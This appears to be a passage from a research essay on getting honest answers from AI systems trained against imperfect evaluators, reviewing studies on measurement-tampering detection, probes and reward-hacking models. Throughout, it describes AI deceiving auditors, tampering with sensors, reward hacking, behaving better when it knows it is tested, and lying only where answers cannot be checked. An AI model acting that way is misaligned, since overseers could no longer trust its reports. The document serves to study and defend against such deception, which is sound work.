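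The ambiguity in Theorem 5.2 is easy to reproduce on a small scale. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted ones, they sometimes all indicate success when there was none. A detector may be trained on the measurements and on which examples are trusted, but it has no access to the true outcomes of the untrusted examples.

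One set consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" each run code, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code has rigged the shine reading and the description. The training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted ones were fake successes like this.

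Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a real success above a fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the diamond programs, four methods beat simple training on the trusted examples. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether those methods came close to a detector trained on the true answers.

The results for stories written by GPT-4 were more worrying. In these stories, an AI has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. A probe trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the rest, so it tended to rank the fakes higher. The best method learned to detect tampering from cases where the measurements disagreed. It did better than the simple methods but was far from perfect. In a fourth set, the task was to judge whether computer programs were correct, and the trusted examples were functions of at most four lines.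 None of the special methods helped there.

These were small models by current standards, and none of them had learned to lie. The experiments show that a detector can do well on the trusted cases without learning to detect the truth.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on Llama 3.1 models. One method trains a probe on easy labelled statements that compare two numbers, then applies it to harder tasks. Others use no labels and look for a property that separates a statement from its opposite. The hope is that this property is truth.

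Both kinds of method could pick up a more prominent property instead of the intended one. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the question was whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness.

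The easy-to-hard probe also had one clear success. On the larger Llama model, it distinguished safe computer commands from malicious ones with a score of 0.87, where guessing scores 0.5. On the smaller model it scored only 0.67. This suggests that carry-over may improve with more capable models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

None of the methods was much less confident about political opinions than about arithmetic, so their confidence didn't show which questions had a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with. The researchers did not test AIs that deliberately interfere with the methods.

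### Telling the AI how reliable its evaluator is

Harris and colleagues tried to make use of an evaluator's faults by describing in each training prompt how reliable the feedback is. When people use the model, they tell it that the evaluator is ideal and hope it responds accordingly.

In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. A label showed the evaluator's suggestibility, which ranged from 50% to 150%. This was the reward for accepting a wrong sum as a percentage of the reward for rejecting it, so above 100% the model earned more by agreeing with the user's mistakes. In the final test, the label was set to 0%, a value the model had never seen.

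| Training | Wrong sums accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The model learned to respond to the label in six of the nine training runs with correct labels, a difference between runs that the average does not show. The test was also fairly easy, because training already rewarded correct answers at labels below 100% and the model only had to continue the pattern.

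In the other experiment, all the training articles were politically slanted and carried labels naming the slant. When Harris and colleagues then asked the model for unbiased answers, 64.8% were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. Even with labels, the model was less even-handed than the original, which had no slanted training and scored 82.0%.

For a physics simulator, the label could give the simulator's estimated error on each question, and people could later ask for the answer that a simulator with no error would confirm. The Alignment Research Center had already described a weakness in this kind of labelling. No training example carries the label "no error", so an AI might take that label as a sign that the prompt is unusual instead of as a request for the truth.

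*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to take on an additional role, an "honest persona" that reviews the main model's work. Most of its measurements come from a single model that Anthropic built to exploit flaws in its rewards, and the method has not been tested on other kinds of misbehaviour. The persona sometimes wrote an accurate review but then gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict, and users can persuade it to abandon its role.

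### Better physics is not more honesty

The clearest evidence that training on a simulator carries over to other questions is about ability, not honesty. After Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models on MuJoCo's answers, all five models they tested scored higher on olympiad mechanics, by 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points. That is only three to six more correct answers per model on a set of 77 problems. On an Indian entrance exam, one model's score rose from 34.4% to 52.3%.

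The training also helped with situations the scene generator could not produce, such as a rocket leaving a planet near a star. The original model failed that problem in all eight attempts, and the trained model solved it in four.

How the trainers used the simulator made a large difference. The smallest model scored 5.7% on the olympiad problems before training. Training raised its score to only 7.1% when the questions included ones that a model could answer by ignoring part of the scene, but to 13.2% when those were left out. In a separate comparison, a larger model's olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9% after it was trained to imitate solutions written by stronger models.

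None of this shows that honesty carries over. The olympiad problems have known answers, and the models had no reason to give false ones. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator both need to understand mechanics, so both should improve. Greater ability also makes an AI better at predicting the simulator's mistakes.

The gain from removing shortcut questions suggests a way to train for honesty. Copying the simulator is also a shortcut, so trainers could add questions that the simulator gets wrong and reward the AI for predicting the measured value. Drops from 60 metres would work, because engineers have timed them and know the simulator's error. This would teach the AI not to copy that simulator on that kind of question, but it might still learn to copy the people who choose the measurements.

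### If the AI can tell what people will check

Trainers can't check every answer, but random checks go a long way. If they check a fraction c of the answers and the AI tells k lies, the chance of checking at least one lie is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

Checking a random 5% of answers gives a 92% chance of checking at least one of 50 lies. If the simulator contradicts only 90% of the lies it checks, the chance that it contradicts at least one is still 90%. Random checks can also give the right incentive. If the penalty for a false answer is 20 times as large, checking one answer in 20 gives the same expected penalty as checking them all.

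This works only if the AI can't tell which answers people will check:

| What the AI does | Chance that a check covers at least one of 50 lies |
|---|---|
| It lies without knowing which answers people will check | 92% |
| It recognises nine in ten of the checked questions and answers those honestly | 23% |
| It lies only on questions that nobody can check | 0% |

No penalty can make up for the zero in the last row, because multiplying it by any number still gives zero.

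An AI might easily recognise which questions will be checked. Pictures from MuJoCo look like computer graphics, and questions with exact masses and friction coefficients look like exercises. In peralice's programming experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. Good behaviour in an obvious test may therefore not continue outside it.

Checkers can help by writing test questions in the style of real ones and by choosing which answers to check only after the AI has given them, so that the answers can't depend on the choice. Neither measure helps when a question is obviously uncheckable.

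### Waiting for the answer, or measuring in secret

Some questions that can't be checked now will become checkable later. For example, nobody can yet verify an AI's answer about whether it will rain in 30 days, but anyone can record the answer and compare it with the weather on that day. Suppose a fifth of today's uncheckable questions become checkable within a year, and the AI can't tell which. If it lies about ten of these questions, the chance that at least one lie is exposed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

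Delayed checks are more useful for testing than for training, because a training reward could take a year to arrive. They also miss questions that never become checkable. An AI might be honest about next month's weather because people can later check its forecast, and still lie about something that leaves no evidence.

People can also check the AI's answers against measurements hidden from it, such as readings from extra cameras or microphones in the vault. The Alignment Research Center objects that the AI may infer that these sensors exist, perhaps from people's past actions. It could then learn to give the answer a person would reach from all the readings combined, which would make it a better evaluation simulator but still not an honest AI.

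Later experiments can fail too, because the AI might already have tampered with the instruments or machinery they rely on. If people ask another AI to design an experiment that reveals tampering, it might propose one that itself produces the suspicious result. The Alignment Research Center points out that if this is possible in any situation, the result is not evidence of whether anyone tampered earlier.

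These objections are strongest for an AI that acts on the world. An AI that only predicts how long a softball will fall can't interfere with the stopwatch. Trainers could therefore test carry-over fairly directly by training the AI on the simulator's answers for drops of up to 60 metres, secretly timing some drops from a 100-metre tower, and then asking it for the time from that height. An answer near 5.43 seconds would show that it hadn't simply copied the simulator.

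An answer of 5.06 seconds would be harder to interpret, because the AI might now believe the simulator's answer. The trainers could ask it to set a timer that opens a net when the ball arrives. If it sets the timer to 5.43 seconds while still telling people 5.06, it probably knows the true time and is reporting the simulator's instead.
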